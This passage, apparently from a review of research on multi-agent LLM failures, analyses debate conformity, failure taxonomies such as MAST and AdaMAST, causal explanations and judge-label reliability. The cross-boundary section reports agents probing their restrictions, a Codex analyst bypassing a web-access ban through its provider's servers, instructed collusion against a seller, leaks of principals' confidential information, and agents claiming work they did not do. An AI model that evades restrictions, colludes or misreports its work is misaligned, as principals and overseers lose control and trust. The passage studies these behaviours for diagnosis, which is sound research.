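A lift of 1 means the earlier error doesn't help predict the later one, and a lift of 2 means the later error is twice as common after the earlier one. The table's percentages without the earlier error are the reported percentages divided by the lift.

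| Earlier error | Later error | After the earlier error | Without it | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | Tool result ignored | 11.6% | 4.2% | 2.79 |
| Premature consensus | Correction ignored | 16.5% | 10.2% | 1.62 |
| Premature consensus | No recovery after an agent answers "unknown" | 25.5% | 18.9% | 1.35 |
| Tool result ignored | Premature consensus | 70.7% | 51.6% | 1.37 |
| Correction ignored | Premature consensus | 60.4% | 49.5% | 1.22 |

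The highest lift is for a fairly rare error, ignoring a tool result. Premature consensus makes this error nearly three times as likely, but adds only about seven cases per 100 debates. When agents ignore a tool result first, the lift for premature consensus is half as large, but the increase is 19 cases per 100. Anyone choosing which error to prevent needs to know the absolute increase as well as the lift.

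The pattern runs in both directions, so early agreement and neglected evidence may each make the other more likely. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that the figures don't establish causation. A hard question, for example, could lead agents both to misuse a calculator and to settle on the first plausible answer. Premature consensus and persistent wrong framing, the two most common finer labels, often occur in the same debate, but their lift is close to 1, which means they occur together about as often as they would if they were unrelated.

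The order of events is also somewhat uncertain. In a separate set of 304 debates, a model checked each debate twice for premature consensus, using nearly identical definitions. The two passes agreed on whether it had occurred in 81% of the debates (kappa 0.62). Where both found it, they agreed on the starting round 81% of the time. Errors of that size in the starting round could easily weaken or create some of the smaller lifts.

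Pitre and colleagues used those 304 debates to train a program to predict premature consensus from only the agents' answers and confidence. It predicted 69% of the cases, and 60% of its warnings were right. In the paper's introduction, they claim "very high recall", which better describes a much simpler rule of warning whenever the agents disagree. That rule caught 97% of the cases, but fewer than half of its warnings were right.

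### What happens to a correct minority

Sometimes only a minority of agents get the right answer in the first round. Pitre and colleagues found that the group ended with a wrong answer despite a correct minority in 13.5% of all debates, and adopted the minority's correct answer in 5.8%. Correct minorities therefore lost about 70% of the time.

They did worse in larger groups. By the same calculation, they lost 59% of the time among three agents, 78% among five and 88% among seven. Part of the reason may be that one correct agent has to persuade only one other to form a majority in a group of three, but three others in a group of seven.

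But a vote without discussion would have defeated every one of these minorities, and the emphasis on their suppression obscures a substantial gain from debate. The first-round majority was right in 38.7% of the debates, while the final answer was right in 55.8%. The debates overturned a wrong initial majority in 20.7% of cases and abandoned a right one in only 3.6%.

The gain varies a lot by task. On the ethics questions, groups abandoned a correct majority answer in 12.3% of debates and corrected a wrong one in 3.3%, so discussion made them less accurate. On the medical questions, the opposite happened, and 56% of debates moved from a wrong majority to a correct answer. Very few of those corrections came from an agent that had been right from the start. Half of the medical debates contain an answer of "unknown", so some of the apparent wrong majorities may have consisted of agents that hadn't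 yet chosen an answer.

*Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites Choi and colleagues, who found that debate was no more accurate than independent answering once they controlled for how the answers were combined. Adding an outside referee may not help much either. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* cites an experiment in which a model read the whole debate and could overturn the majority. Only 42.7% of its changes were correct, so it lowered accuracy.

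*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time, but majority pressure made other agents less likely to correct themselves. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measured this conformity in a small model, Qwen3-8B. In ordinary debates on four benchmarks, correct agents in the minority switched to a wrong majority's answer between 22.5% and 51.4% of the time, and wrong agents in the minority switched to a correct majority's answer between 65.2% and 79.3% of the time.

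Conformity helps when the majority is right, so simply making agents more stubborn would lose that benefit. The same researchers trained agents to choose whom to consult and how to revise their answers. Harmful conformity fell to between 12.5% and 18.3%, and helpful conformity rose above 82% on every benchmark. The agents could therefore learn when to conform, at least on questions with clear answers.

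### Agents with separate owners

Debating agents usually see everything the others write, whereas agents with different owners may have to ask for every fact. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar and colleagues studied agents that act for separate principals, meaning the people or organisations they work for, such as the buyer and the seller in a negotiation.

Each agent ran in its own sealed computing environment, with private documents, tools, passwords and instructions. It could list the other agents, send them messages and wait for replies. Only the lead agent could submit the finished work. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios. The agents' interests matched in 374 scenarios, for example when a lead lawyer's agent had to collect documents from specialists. The interests partly diverged in 56 and were opposed in 58.

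The agents used much newer models than those in the MAST data. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 ran in Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex, and Grok 4.6 in Cursor. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are harnesses, programs that give a model its tools and run it as an agent.

Shekkizhar and colleagues scored the runs in three layers. The environment layer records what happened, including tool calls and files written. The outcome layer tests whether the submitted work is correct, for example by checking a database or having a judge model apply a list of criteria. The conduct layer covers behaviour in the messages, such as leaking private information, making things up or being disloyal to the principal. An agent that reports "I have no access to that file" may be right, mistaken or lying, and only the environment layer can show whether it had access.

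To build the taxonomy, the researchers first used software to tag events such as an unanswered request. They then used open coding, as Cemri and colleagues had for MAST, and checked the important tags against the logs. They identified 20 failure modes in four categories. The last column gives the closest MAST mode to each, according to their comparison.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Closest MAST mode |
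|---|---|---|
| **Discovery and delegation** | | |
| Silent lead | The lead never contacts an agent that has material it needs | No request for clarification |
| Wording-driven discovery | An agent contacts another only if the task names what the other has | None |
| Undiscovered capability | An agent decides that it can't do something after one of several routes fails | None |
| Delegation without integration | An agent asks for help and doesn't use the reply | Ignored input |
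| Scope distortion | An agent passes on a task but changes its limits, such as a maximum price | Disobeyed task specification |
| **Grounding and consistency** | | |
| Misdirected request | An agent asks another to analyse material that only the first one has | No request for clarification |
| Filing with a request outstanding | An agent submits the work before a reply arrives | Premature termination |
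| Confident false missing | An agent declares a document unavailable without asking the agent that has it | None |
| Inconsistent cross-party record | Two agents file records that should match but don't | None |
| Lineage discontinuity | Nobody can trace an action back to the instruction that authorised it | None |
| **Verification** | | |
| No re-check | An agent never tests another's claim | Missing or incomplete check |
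| Filing on unchecked corroboration | An agent treats another's report of evidence as the evidence itself | Missing or incomplete check |
| Detection without consequence | An agent notices a contradiction and acts as if it hadn't | Incorrect check |
| Undrawn conclusion | An agent has all the facts that reveal a contradiction but never connects them | Reasoning-action mismatch |
| **Conduct and fidelity** | | |
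| Asserted capability | An agent claims to have done something that it didn't do | Reasoning-action mismatch |
| Private state in the conversation | An agent reveals what its principal would keep private | Withheld information, with the meaning changed |
| Instruction over evidence | An agent follows a private instruction after contrary evidence has arrived | Disobeyed task specification, with the meaning changed |
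| Collusion against the mechanism | Agents coordinate to defeat rules that a principal relies on | None |
| Environment probing | An agent searches for a way around its restrictions | Disobeyed role specification |
| Temporal-validity failure | An agent acts on an approval outside the period when it applies | None |

Seven of the 20 modes have no MAST counterpart. Shekkizhar and colleagues say that these modes require separate principals, private information or a sealed environment, but this seems doubtful for some of them. For example, a single agent whose browser tool fails could conclude that it has no web access, when another tool would have worked.

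A more fundamental difference is that an agent may be right to withhold information from an agent with a different owner. A programmer agent that hides a bug from the tester fails the user they both serve, but a seller's agent is supposed to hide the lowest price its principal will accept, and fails if it reveals that price. An annotator who marks only whether an agent withheld information would get the seller's agent's score the wrong way round.

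### Asking, waiting and checking

The legal scenarios tested whether a lead agent would look for documents that other agents had. The task sometimes named the missing documents and their holders, and sometimes left the lead to work out that something was missing. Leads mostly contacted other agents when the task's wording prompted them to. Having a directory of the other agents made little difference. One Claude lead, preparing a notice to preserve evidence, contacted none of the four available agents on the grounds that they were "peer specialists with no role in this deliverable".

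The paper's introduction overstates this finding by claiming that agents contact others only when the task explicitly directs them to. In one published run, the task wording hid the gap, but a Codex lead noticed that it had only four of the eight source documents and asked whether the communications analyst had the rest. Task wording had a strong influence, but agents could sometimes find the gap themselves.

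In two runs of a legal scenario that required comparing experts' calculations of market share, the lead agents missed a document in different ways. A Codex lead contacted none of its three specialists and wrote that the main expert report had not been provided, although the technical specialist had it. That run scored 0.75. A Cursor lead contacted its specialists, who also began to message each other. The technical specialist was waiting for the financial analyst, and the lead submitted the work before the technical specialist's assessment arrived. That run scored 0.95.

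Larger teams submitted too early more often. This can happen even if the lead is no worse at judging when to stop, because a larger team has more replies to wait for. If each agent has a 90% chance of replying in time, the chance that all of them do is 81% for two agents and 66% for four. The messaging system also didn't distinguish an agent that was still working from one that would never reply.

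When replies did arrive, the agents mostly accepted them without checking. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another's factual claim. In one scenario, a team had to report the result of the 2026 football World Cup final, which its models couldn't know from training. In one run, only a Cursor analyst had web access. The environment blocked its built-in search tool twice, so it told the others that it couldn't get online, and the team scored zero. In another run, a Codex analyst in the same position found the score with an ordinary command-line request.

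This finding is also easy to exaggerate, because the researchers' count includes cases where no direct check was possible. An agent without web access can't repeat a web search, and an agent can't open another principal's private files. Some agents also redid each other's calculations or questioned claims that conflicted with their own records.

In one such case, a shopping agent wanted eight tents. The merchant's agent said that only two were available, but the shopper found a public warehouse notice that suggested otherwise and asked how many were really in stock. The merchant had 40, but its agent refused to answer. Despite its well-founded doubts, the shopper gave up and recorded that no purchase was possible.

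Checks worked better when the procedure required them. In one software release, a Claude agent had to compare a trained model with a reference. It rejected the first version because the outputs differed and approved a later version that matched exactly. Nothing could go ahead until the agent had run the test, so it didn't need to be suspicious to catch the problem.

### A good outcome with a breach inside it

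A dispute over poor service shows why the researchers scored conduct separately. A vendor's agent and a client's agent, both running on Claude Sonnet, had to agree on compensation. The vendor's agent revealed confidential information about why a maintenance job had overrun to justify refusing credit for it. It told the client that the client's own traffic had triggered an emergency reversal of the update.

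The two agents then filed matching settlements of $24,000 in credits, with an amended promise about service availability. All ten outcome checks passed, five for each side. These included whether the credit was within the permitted limits and whether the two filings agreed. None covered confidentiality, so the perfect score was no evidence that the vendor's agent had protected its principal.

A conduct judge scored the disclosure 4 out of 10. The paper doesn't specify which end of the scale is worse, but agents that colluded scored 9 and those that refused scored 1, so 4 is probably a moderate breach. In another run, a seller's agent scored 9 for revealing the lowest price the seller would accept on a commercial lease. The parties had already agreed on the terms, so the leak couldn't have changed that deal, though it could weaken the seller in the next one.

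Outcome scores can even reward misconduct. In a World Cup run where no agent was supposed to have web access, a Codex analyst could still reach OpenAI's servers because its model ran there. It searched the web through them and got the right answer, and its team received full marks.

The researchers designed the scenarios as a diagnostic tool and deliberately made some of them tempting. They privately instructed some agents to cover up evidence and told some car buyers' agents to cooperate against the seller. In one run with the instructions to cooperate, the Codex and Cursor buyers colluded while the Opus and Sonnet buyers refused, but no buyers colluded without those instructions. These runs show what agents can do under pressure, but not how often agents with ordinary instructions would do it.

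Shekkizhar and colleagues note in their limitations section that they relied on analysis agents to tag most of the traces, so they may have missed other failures. They checked the most consequential tags by hand, but they don't offer comparable failure rates. They also ran all the Anthropic models in Claude Code and matched the other models to harnesses that suited them. If Codex leads ask fewer questions than Claude Code leads, the cause could be the model, the harness or both.

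### Taxonomies made for one system

A builder could make a new list of failures from each system's own traces instead of using a fixed one. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), several of whom also created MAST, propose a method for this called AdaMAST in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*. They argue that a general list can't anticipate failures that depend on a particular role or subject, such as a programming agent choosing the wrong kind of algorithm.

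AdaMAST sets only three headings in advance, based on where a repair would go. System-level failures require changes to the software around the agents, role-specific failures require changes to a role, and domain-specific failures require more knowledge of the subject. Models read a sample of traces, identify the roles and propose failure modes under each heading. They then merge duplicates and discard modes that the traces don't support.

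Before anyone uses the list, four model annotators apply it to five held-out traces. The system accepts the list if their average kappa reaches 0.75 and the list covers enough of the failures. Otherwise it edits the list and tries again, for up to five rounds. The researchers point out that passing this test means the annotators apply the list consistently, not that its labels are correct. The kappa also measures agreement on broad areas of failure, which is easier to reach than agreement on individual failure modes.

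They therefore compared the labels with experts' annotations of 117 traces from TRAIL, a collection with its own handmade taxonomy. A panel of four models agreed better with the experts when it used AdaMAST's list (kappa 0.68) than when it used TRAIL's (0.52). That comparison counted a category if any one of the models chose it. When the researchers required two models to choose it, agreement for AdaMAST's list fell to 0.50, but better prompts and a round of discussion among the models raised it to 0.73.

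The lists of failure modes for different subjects had little in common. The average Jaccard overlap across six domains was 0.14, the same as for two lists of 16 modes that share four. A list for science questions included violations of physical laws, while one for a simulated marketplace included failures to use bargaining power. A programming team with several roles produced 13 role-specific modes, and a simple solver and verifier for mathematics produced none. When the researchers reduced each list to general failures such as looping or running out of context, the overlap rose to 0.50.

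The overlap of 0.14 may exaggerate how different the systems are. AdaMAST has a separate heading for domain-specific failures, so its design accounts for part of the low overlap. It also produced between 13 and 21 failure modes for the same mathematics benchmark, depending on how many traces it processed. If two lists for one system can differ that much, some of the difference between domains is probably noise.

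AdaMAST has a modest practical advantage over MAST. The researchers had a coding agent running on GPT-5 try to fix 50 real bugs. It fixed 25 without pausing to review its work, 30 with free-form reviews, 34 with MAST as a review checklist and 35 with its own AdaMAST list. A one-bug difference in a single run is too small to show which list is better. In a larger test on 655 mathematics problems, the researchers used each list to guide an automated redesign of a team of agents. The team redesigned with AdaMAST got 91.9% right, compared with 89.5% with MAST and 87.9% with free-form feedback.

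A list from the wrong domain could still be useful. On a 40-question science test, scores with lists made for mathematics and programming were 2.2 and 4.5 percentage points lower than with the matching list, a difference of less than two questions in each case. For choosing the best of five attempts at a task, lists from other domains often worked as well as the matching list.

A fixed list of failures can serve as a common core for many agent teams, and MAST works surprisingly well even for single agents. But the list is incomplete, because it would miss premature consensus in a debate, and it would count it as a failure when a negotiator rightly keeps a secret. A list made for one system covers more of that system's failures, but builders who use different lists can't compare how often their teams make the same mistake, such as repeating themselves.

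A list of failure modes can become outdated even for a single system. During one long AdaMAST experiment, in which software repeatedly redesigned a mathematics team, 12 of 28 failure modes had stopped appearing by the team's 92nd version. Because AdaMAST also revised the list during the experiment, a builder would have to label the old and new traces with the same version of the list to find out whether failures had declined.

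## Four explanations of why teams fail

Even a complete list of failure modes doesn't explain why the failures happen. The failed AppWorld login has at least four possible explanations. The team's design may have been at fault, since the builder could have made every app agent report its app's login rules before any agent tried to log in. The model may have been too weak, since a more capable one might have acted on the documentation it had just read. The interaction between the agents may have failed, if the phone agent didn't infer that the supervisor lacked the rule. Or dividing the work may have been a mistake, since a single agent with the documentation and the user's details in one record would have had nothing to pass on. Researchers and builders have defended all four explanations, and most of them defend more than one.

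### The team's design

Cemri and colleagues emphasise design most. They conjecture that better base models will not be enough, mainly by analogy with human organisations, which can fail catastrophically if their structure is flawed, however capable their members are. For example, a hospital full of excellent doctors may still give a patient the wrong drug if nobody is responsible for telling the next shift about the patient's allergies.

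The analogy draws on two lines of research. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems such as nuclear plants, where parts interact in unexpected ways and there is little time to correct an error. Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that run dangerous operations with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers. Cemri and colleagues conclude that well-defined design principles can prevent failures. But Perrow doubted that better organisation could make the riskiest systems safe, so this research supports the claim that structure matters more strongly than it supports the claim that a builder can always find a structure that works.

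The analogy also assumes that the members are capable, which someone who blames the model would dispute. Most of the MAST runs used GPT-4o or weaker models. A builder can also put a better model behind every agent in an afternoon, much faster than a hospital could replace its whole staff with better doctors.

Cemri and colleagues also have a more direct argument. They raised ChatDev's success rate by changing its roles and checks while keeping the same model. This is evidence that design matters, but not that it matters more than the model. They acknowledge that some failures, such as invented facts, come from the models' own limits, and that high reliability may require changes to both the models and the design. They also deliberately concentrated on failures that better design could reduce, so their list naturally contains many of them.

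Later papers have sometimes presented the conjecture as a finding. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* credits MAST with showing that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination rather than from limitations of the base model. The figure matches the sum of the first two category totals in MAST's second version, but those totals don't measure how much the base model contributed to the failures.

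The same paper argues, more usefully, that coordination should be treated as a separate layer of the system. This layer sits between the agent layer below (the model and its role prompt) and the information layer above (the data, tools and documents that agents can use). It determines which agents exist, who can message whom, who decides, when agents wait for each other, how their answers combine and when they stop. In the AppWorld team, the app documentation belongs to the information layer, and the supervisor's power to declare an errand finished belongs to the coordination layer.

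If coordination is separable, a builder should be able to predict a team's typical failures from its coordination plan before running the team. MAST doesn't offer this, because it describes failures without linking them to the arrangements that produce them. The paper makes such predictions for five arrangements running on one model. Three of the five held in a first test, and the paper doesn't claim to have found laws that apply to other models or subjects.

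Separating the layers also reveals a weakness in many comparisons. The paper cites a proof by Ao and colleagues that if two teams differ in both arrangement and information, nobody can attribute a difference in their results to the arrangement. A team with a planner may do better only because the planner read more documents.

### The model

According to this explanation, teams fail because their agents are bad at following instructions, keeping track of long conversations and checking work, and each new generation of models is better at these things. Hardly anyone defends the pure version, in which the team's structure doesn't matter. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, which reports that the advantage of teams over single agents shrinks as models improve. On one set of programming problems, it fell from 16 percentage points with an early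 ChatGPT model to 1.2 with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

A team's shrinking advantage over a single agent is weaker evidence for the model explanation than it may seem. Suppose a better model raises the single agent's success rate from 50% to 90% and the team's from 70% to 92%. The team's advantage drops from 20 points to two. The team's large improvement supports the idea that the model caused many of its failures, but the smaller gap mainly reflects how few problems the single agent now leaves unsolved.

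Gao and colleagues give the clearest version of the model explanation. They explain the results by drawing a team as a network in which agents are points and messages are lines. A team can't do better than the agent with the hardest subtask, so if a problem needs a proof that the model can't produce, adding three more copies of the model to plan, review and summarise won't help.

An agent may also receive more input than it can handle. In one programming team, an analyst and a tester raised so many unnecessary special cases that the coder failed a task it might otherwise have completed. Gao and colleagues attribute this to hallucination and overthinking, which they call "intrinsic challenges of LLMs", but they add that teams worsen the problem by giving agents more to read.

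Gao and colleagues come closest to supporting the model explanation, but they partly blame the division of work for information lost along a chain of agents. They point out that judging which details are safe to drop requires knowledge of the whole problem, which is harder to have when a task is divided. In one mathematics debate, a solver found the correct answer, 55. A summariser then reported that the solvers' results were inconsistent and left out the correct solution, and in the next round the same solver answered 28.

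Some builders expect better models to make parts of a system unnecessary. *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives an example from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. In 2024, many large models were bad at producing edits in the required format, so coding tools had a large model describe each change and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often misread slightly ambiguous descriptions. By mid-2025, large models no longer had trouble with the format, so builders usually had one model decide on the edit and make it.

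Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, from January 2026, likewise treats the limits beyond which a single agent needs help as practical guidelines that will shift as models improve. In October 2026, Anthropic advised builders on when to merge subagents, the helpers that a lead agent directs, back into the lead agent. It reported that using fewer subagents could improve quality and reduce cost. But this advice depends on software that gradually reveals documents and tools to the agent, so a better model isn't the only reason one agent can replace a team.

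Better models could instead make teams work. Yan expected the ability to pass context between agents to "come for free" as single agents became better at communicating with people. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that developers will train for cooperation directly. If the model is the problem, failed team runs may become less common, either because teams stop failing or because builders stop using them.

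### What agents know about each other

Someone giving directions names the streets for a tourist but may tell a neighbour just to turn left at the bakery. This takes theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or wants. An agent needs something similar to write a useful message. The phone agent had to recognise that the supervisor hadn't read the documentation and that knowing the username rule would change what the supervisor sent.

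Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures between agents happen because the agents fail to model each other's need for information, which they call a collapse of theory of mind. Message standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents from different providers, help when two systems use incompatible formats. But the agents in the MAST runs were part of the same framework and wrote to each other in ordinary language, so the phone agent could have written "the username is a phone number" at any time.

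They are right that incompatible formats can't explain these failures, but their conclusion about theory of mind doesn't follow from that alone. The phone agent may have overlooked the rule when it read the documentation, or it may have noticed the supervisor's mistake and followed the instruction anyway. The message would be missing from the trace in either case.

Their doubts about message standards and simple prompt changes are more persuasive. A rule about username formats won't help when the next failure involves a time zone or an expired card. A builder can't write a rule for every fact that one agent might need from another, so at some point an agent has to judge what is worth mentioning. Cemri and colleagues suggest structuring the content of messages better and training models to infer what other agents need, and they expect a combination to work best.

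This makes the interaction explanation partly a version of the model explanation, because poor theory of mind would be a weakness of the model, though it appears only when the model has a partner. The two explanations still differ, because a model could become much better at mathematics or programming without becoming better at judging what a partner needs.

In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) looked for this weakness in MAST's data. They tried to turn each trace labeled with inter-agent misalignment into a test question about what a partner knew. A trace qualified only if the partner had an identifiable role, belief or piece of knowledge, another agent acted without taking it into account, and the trace supported a better action and a clear answer. In one AppWorld run that qualified, a supervisor was working with passwords when the Spotify agent needed an access token.

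Only 39 of the 242 traces they examined, or 16%, qualified. They had already excluded 258 mathematics traces from AG2, because the solver's partner in those runs was a program that only executed code and so had no beliefs to misjudge. The 16% isn't an estimate of how often poor theory of mind causes misalignment, because a real case may leave too little evidence for a clear question, and a trace that qualifies may have another cause. But the result is a good reason not to treat the whole misalignment category, almost a third of MAST's labels, as evidence about theory of mind.

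Newer models provide some support for this explanation. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, describes teams in which one Devin manages several others. The managers wrongly assumed that the agents under them had the same information they did. They also gave overly detailed instructions about code they barely knew, and the agents under them did not, by default, send back messages for the rest of the team. Yan blames training, since the models had not learned in settings where they needed to work this way, and expects the next generation to start improving. He gives no failure rates, so it's hard to tell how common these problems were.

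### The decision to divide the work

In a 2025 essay, Yan argued more radically that builders should avoid most teams. He imagines a team copying the mobile game *Flappy Bird*. One agent builds a background that looks like *Super Mario Bros.*, another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a third has to combine the two.

Giving both agents the original request would help, but they could still misunderstand it, because its meaning may depend on a long conversation with the user or on something an earlier agent discovered. Yan therefore recommends sharing full traces instead of individual messages. Even with the same history, two agents working at the same time can't see each other's choices, and may produce a bird and a background in different visual styles. Yan writes that "actions carry implicit decisions", and those decisions can conflict even when each is reasonable.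 His default is a single agent that performs every step in order. For very long tasks, he adds a model that compresses the history, which he admits is hard to get right.

Better theory of mind would not fully solve this problem. An agent that knew exactly what its partner needed would still have to report every choice of colour, speed and file structure that might matter, and its partner would have to read every report. With enough reporting, each agent ends up with nearly the whole history in its context, and the team loses much of the benefit of separate contexts.

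Anthropic's 2026 guidance supports part of this argument. Anthropic recommends starting with one agent, and has seen teams of developers spend months on elaborate systems and then find that better prompts for a single agent worked equally well. It suggests dividing work by what each agent needs to know, and particularly warns against dividing it by type, with one agent writing features, another writing tests and a third reviewing, because every handoff loses context. ChatDev and MetaGPT divide their work roughly by type.

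The best-known case for dividing work, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), appeared the day after Yan's first essay. It describes a lead agent that sends several subagents to search at the same time. One task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The search for one company's directors depends little on the search for another's, so the subagents can read a great deal separately and return short lists. On Anthropic's internal test, a team of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%.

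That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work. Anthropic writes that teams succeed mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". Its single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams about 15 times as many. It also concedes that teams are a poor fit for tasks where all agents need the same context, and that most programming tasks have fewer independent parts than research does. Anthropic and Yan therefore disagree less than it seems, because Yan's example is a program whose parts must match, and Anthropic's is a search whose parts hardly depend on each other.

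One of Anthropic's early failures favours the design explanation. The lead agent simply told its subagents to research the semiconductor shortage. One investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic kept the work divided but taught the lead to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

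By April 2026, Yan had narrowed his position, reporting that teams work when several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes. Cognition found that a reviewer caught bugs best when it had not seen the programmer's history, partly because models reason less well over long records. This is an exception to Yan's earlier rule that agents should share all their context.

Epoch AI is more optimistic and believes that most economically relevant tasks can be split, particularly if subagents occasionally share context. That may be true, but agents that share context only occasionally must know which choices to share, and this again requires theory of mind.

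### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations can all be true of the same failure, since any one of four remedies might have prevented the failed login. So if a builder measured the percentage of failures each remedy could prevent, the percentages could add up to far more than 100%.

The four explanations differ more clearly in what they predict will happen when a builder changes one thing at a time. The table states each explanation more strongly than most of its supporters would accept.

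| Explanation | Redesign the team, keep the model | Use a better model, keep the team | Give one agent the whole task, keep the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Failures fall substantially | Many coordination failures remain | The agent may beat a badly organised team but loses to a well-organised one on suitable tasks |
| Model | Gains are small or vanish with the next model | Most kinds of failure become rarer | The agent fails on much the same tasks |
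| Interaction | New message formats and general prompts help little, while designs that need fewer messages help more | Failures between agents fall only if the model gets better at judging what others know and need | Withheld and ignored messages disappear, but reasoning errors remain |
| Division of work | Gains come mostly from sharing full histories or leaving decisions to one agent | Conflicting choices persist while agents can't see each other's work | The agent does better on closely connected tasks, but not necessarily on broad searches |

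Finding that a single agent beats a team would do little to show which explanation is right, because the cause could be a bad design, poor communication or the division of work itself. Testing a better model in an unchanged team would be more informative. If reasoning errors fall sharply but agents withhold information as often as before, the result would support the interaction explanation over one based on the model's general ability.

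### Why design has no fixed share of the blame

Even perfect experiments might not reveal what share of failures comes from design, because the value of a good design can depend on the model. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides data that illustrate this. In each of the 588 test problems created for the paper, a system reads tables of share prices and works out which investor could have reached a target profit or loss first or last.

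In the simpler arrangement, one model answers each problem five times, and the most common answer is used. In the other, an expert-designed team extracts the data and does the calculations separately for each investor, and ordinary code compares the results.

| Model | One model, five answers | Expert-designed team | Gain from the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 36.1% | 10.0 points |
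| GPT-5 | 57.0% | 96.5% | 39.5 points |
| Gain from the better model | 30.9 points | 60.4 points | |

Accuracy is 70.4 points higher for the stronger model in a team than for the weaker model on its own. The team accounts for 10.0 of those points (14%) if the builder adds it before upgrading the model, and 39.5 points (56%) if the builder adds it afterwards. Both calculations are correct, and the results give no reason to prefer either order. The 29.5-point difference is a gain that appears only when the builder makes both changes.

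The share would be different again with GPT-4o, which made so many retrieval and calculation errors that the expert-designed team brought no comparable improvement. "Design" is also a loose term here, because the change included splitting the work and having ordinary code make the final comparison. Jwalapuram and colleagues also wrote the problems to suit a team. On the same problems, teams designed automatically by software rarely beat the five-answer method and never did so economically. So even for one model, the apparent effect of design depends on which team the builder tries.

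## Whether the labels identify causes

Supporters of all four explanations cite labelled traces, so it matters whether a label identifies the cause of a failure or only something else that went wrong. Labels are little use for finding causes if annotators can't agree on them, or if the labelled events are just as common in successful runs. Even an event that is typical of failed runs may not have caused a particular failure. The best test is to correct that step, rerun the system from there and see whether it succeeds.

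### How far to trust the labels

MAST's human annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 after about ten hours of discussion between rounds of labelling. Cemri and colleagues then tried the finished definitions on traces from OpenManus and Magentic-One, two systems they had not used when writing the definitions, and got a kappa of 0.79. That is a better guide to how the definitions work on new material, but the sample was small. The researchers released 21 traces that three people had labelled for these tests, and 15 of them came from the earlier rounds, so the 0.79 probably rests on about six traces.

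The judge model's accuracy matters more, because it produced most of the labels. Cemri and colleagues tested it against human labels, first giving it only the definitions and then adding some labelled examples. In the table below, precision is the share of the labels applied by the judge that people had also applied, and recall is the share of the labels applied by people that the judge also applied.

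| The judge's instructions | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 89% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Definitions and labelled examples | 94% | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

An accuracy of 94% is less impressive than it looks, because most of the 14 answers for any trace are "no". Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement that chance alone would produce:

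chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa) = (0.94 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.74

The figures without examples also give a chance agreement of 0.74, which implies that about 15% of the answers were yes, or roughly two failure modes per trace.

These numbers also give an estimate of the judge's false-alarm rate. Out of 1,000 answers, people would have marked about 154 as yes. With a recall of 0.77, the judge would also mark 118 of those as yes, and with a precision of 0.83, it would wrongly mark about 24 others as yes. That is 24 of the 846 real noes, or 2.8%.

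Even that error rate is a serious problem when a failure mode is rare. The next table shows its effect on 1,000 invented runs, assuming that the judge makes errors at the same rate on every mode.

| Runs that really have the failure | Found by the judge | False alarms | Share of the judge's marks that are right | Frequency according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 15 | 27 | 36% | 4% |
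| 400 (40%) | 308 | 17 | 95% | 32% |

The rare failure would appear twice as often in the labels as it actually occurs, and nearly two-thirds of those labels would be wrong. Labels for the common failure would almost all be right, though they would somewhat understate how often it occurs.

The real judge can't have erred at the same rate on every failure mode. In 400 runs on two open models, it marked information as withheld only twice. A false-alarm rate of 2.8% would have produced about 11 marks even if no agent had withheld anything. For that mode, missed cases are a bigger concern than false alarms.

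Some failure modes are also hard to tell apart. Cemri and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.63 between pairs of modes and warn that an automated annotator may confuse failures with similar symptoms but different causes. A causal explanation has to make these distinctions, for example between the phone agent withholding the username format and the supervisor ignoring it.

An audit of models working alone shows how much a judge's labels can depend on its instructions. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), 12 models solved mathematics problems in 11 languages. A judge running on Claude Sonnet 5 looked for "compositional collapse", in which a model identifies a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. Native speakers of the 11 languages checked 179 solutions. They agreed almost perfectly with the judge on whether the answer was right (kappa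 0.932), but hardly at all on whether a wrong answer involved collapse (0.093).

The category was usable, since a second group of native speakers agreed reasonably well with the first (kappa 0.659 on the 121 cases the second group could decide). But the judge had used a broader definition than the people had. When Beesetty gave the same model the human instructions word for word, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636. The MAST judge is less likely to have this problem because its prompt includes the MAST definitions and human-labelled examples, but anyone who rewrites that prompt needs to measure the agreement again.

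Beesetty's original classifier ran its tests in a fixed order and labeled each wrong answer with the first category that matched. Half of the wrong answers had evidence for more than one category, so their labels depended on the order. Across six orders, the share of failures labeled as collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. MAST avoids this problem by marking each failure mode separately, but a scheme that names one main failure per run still needs a way to choose among the categories that fit.

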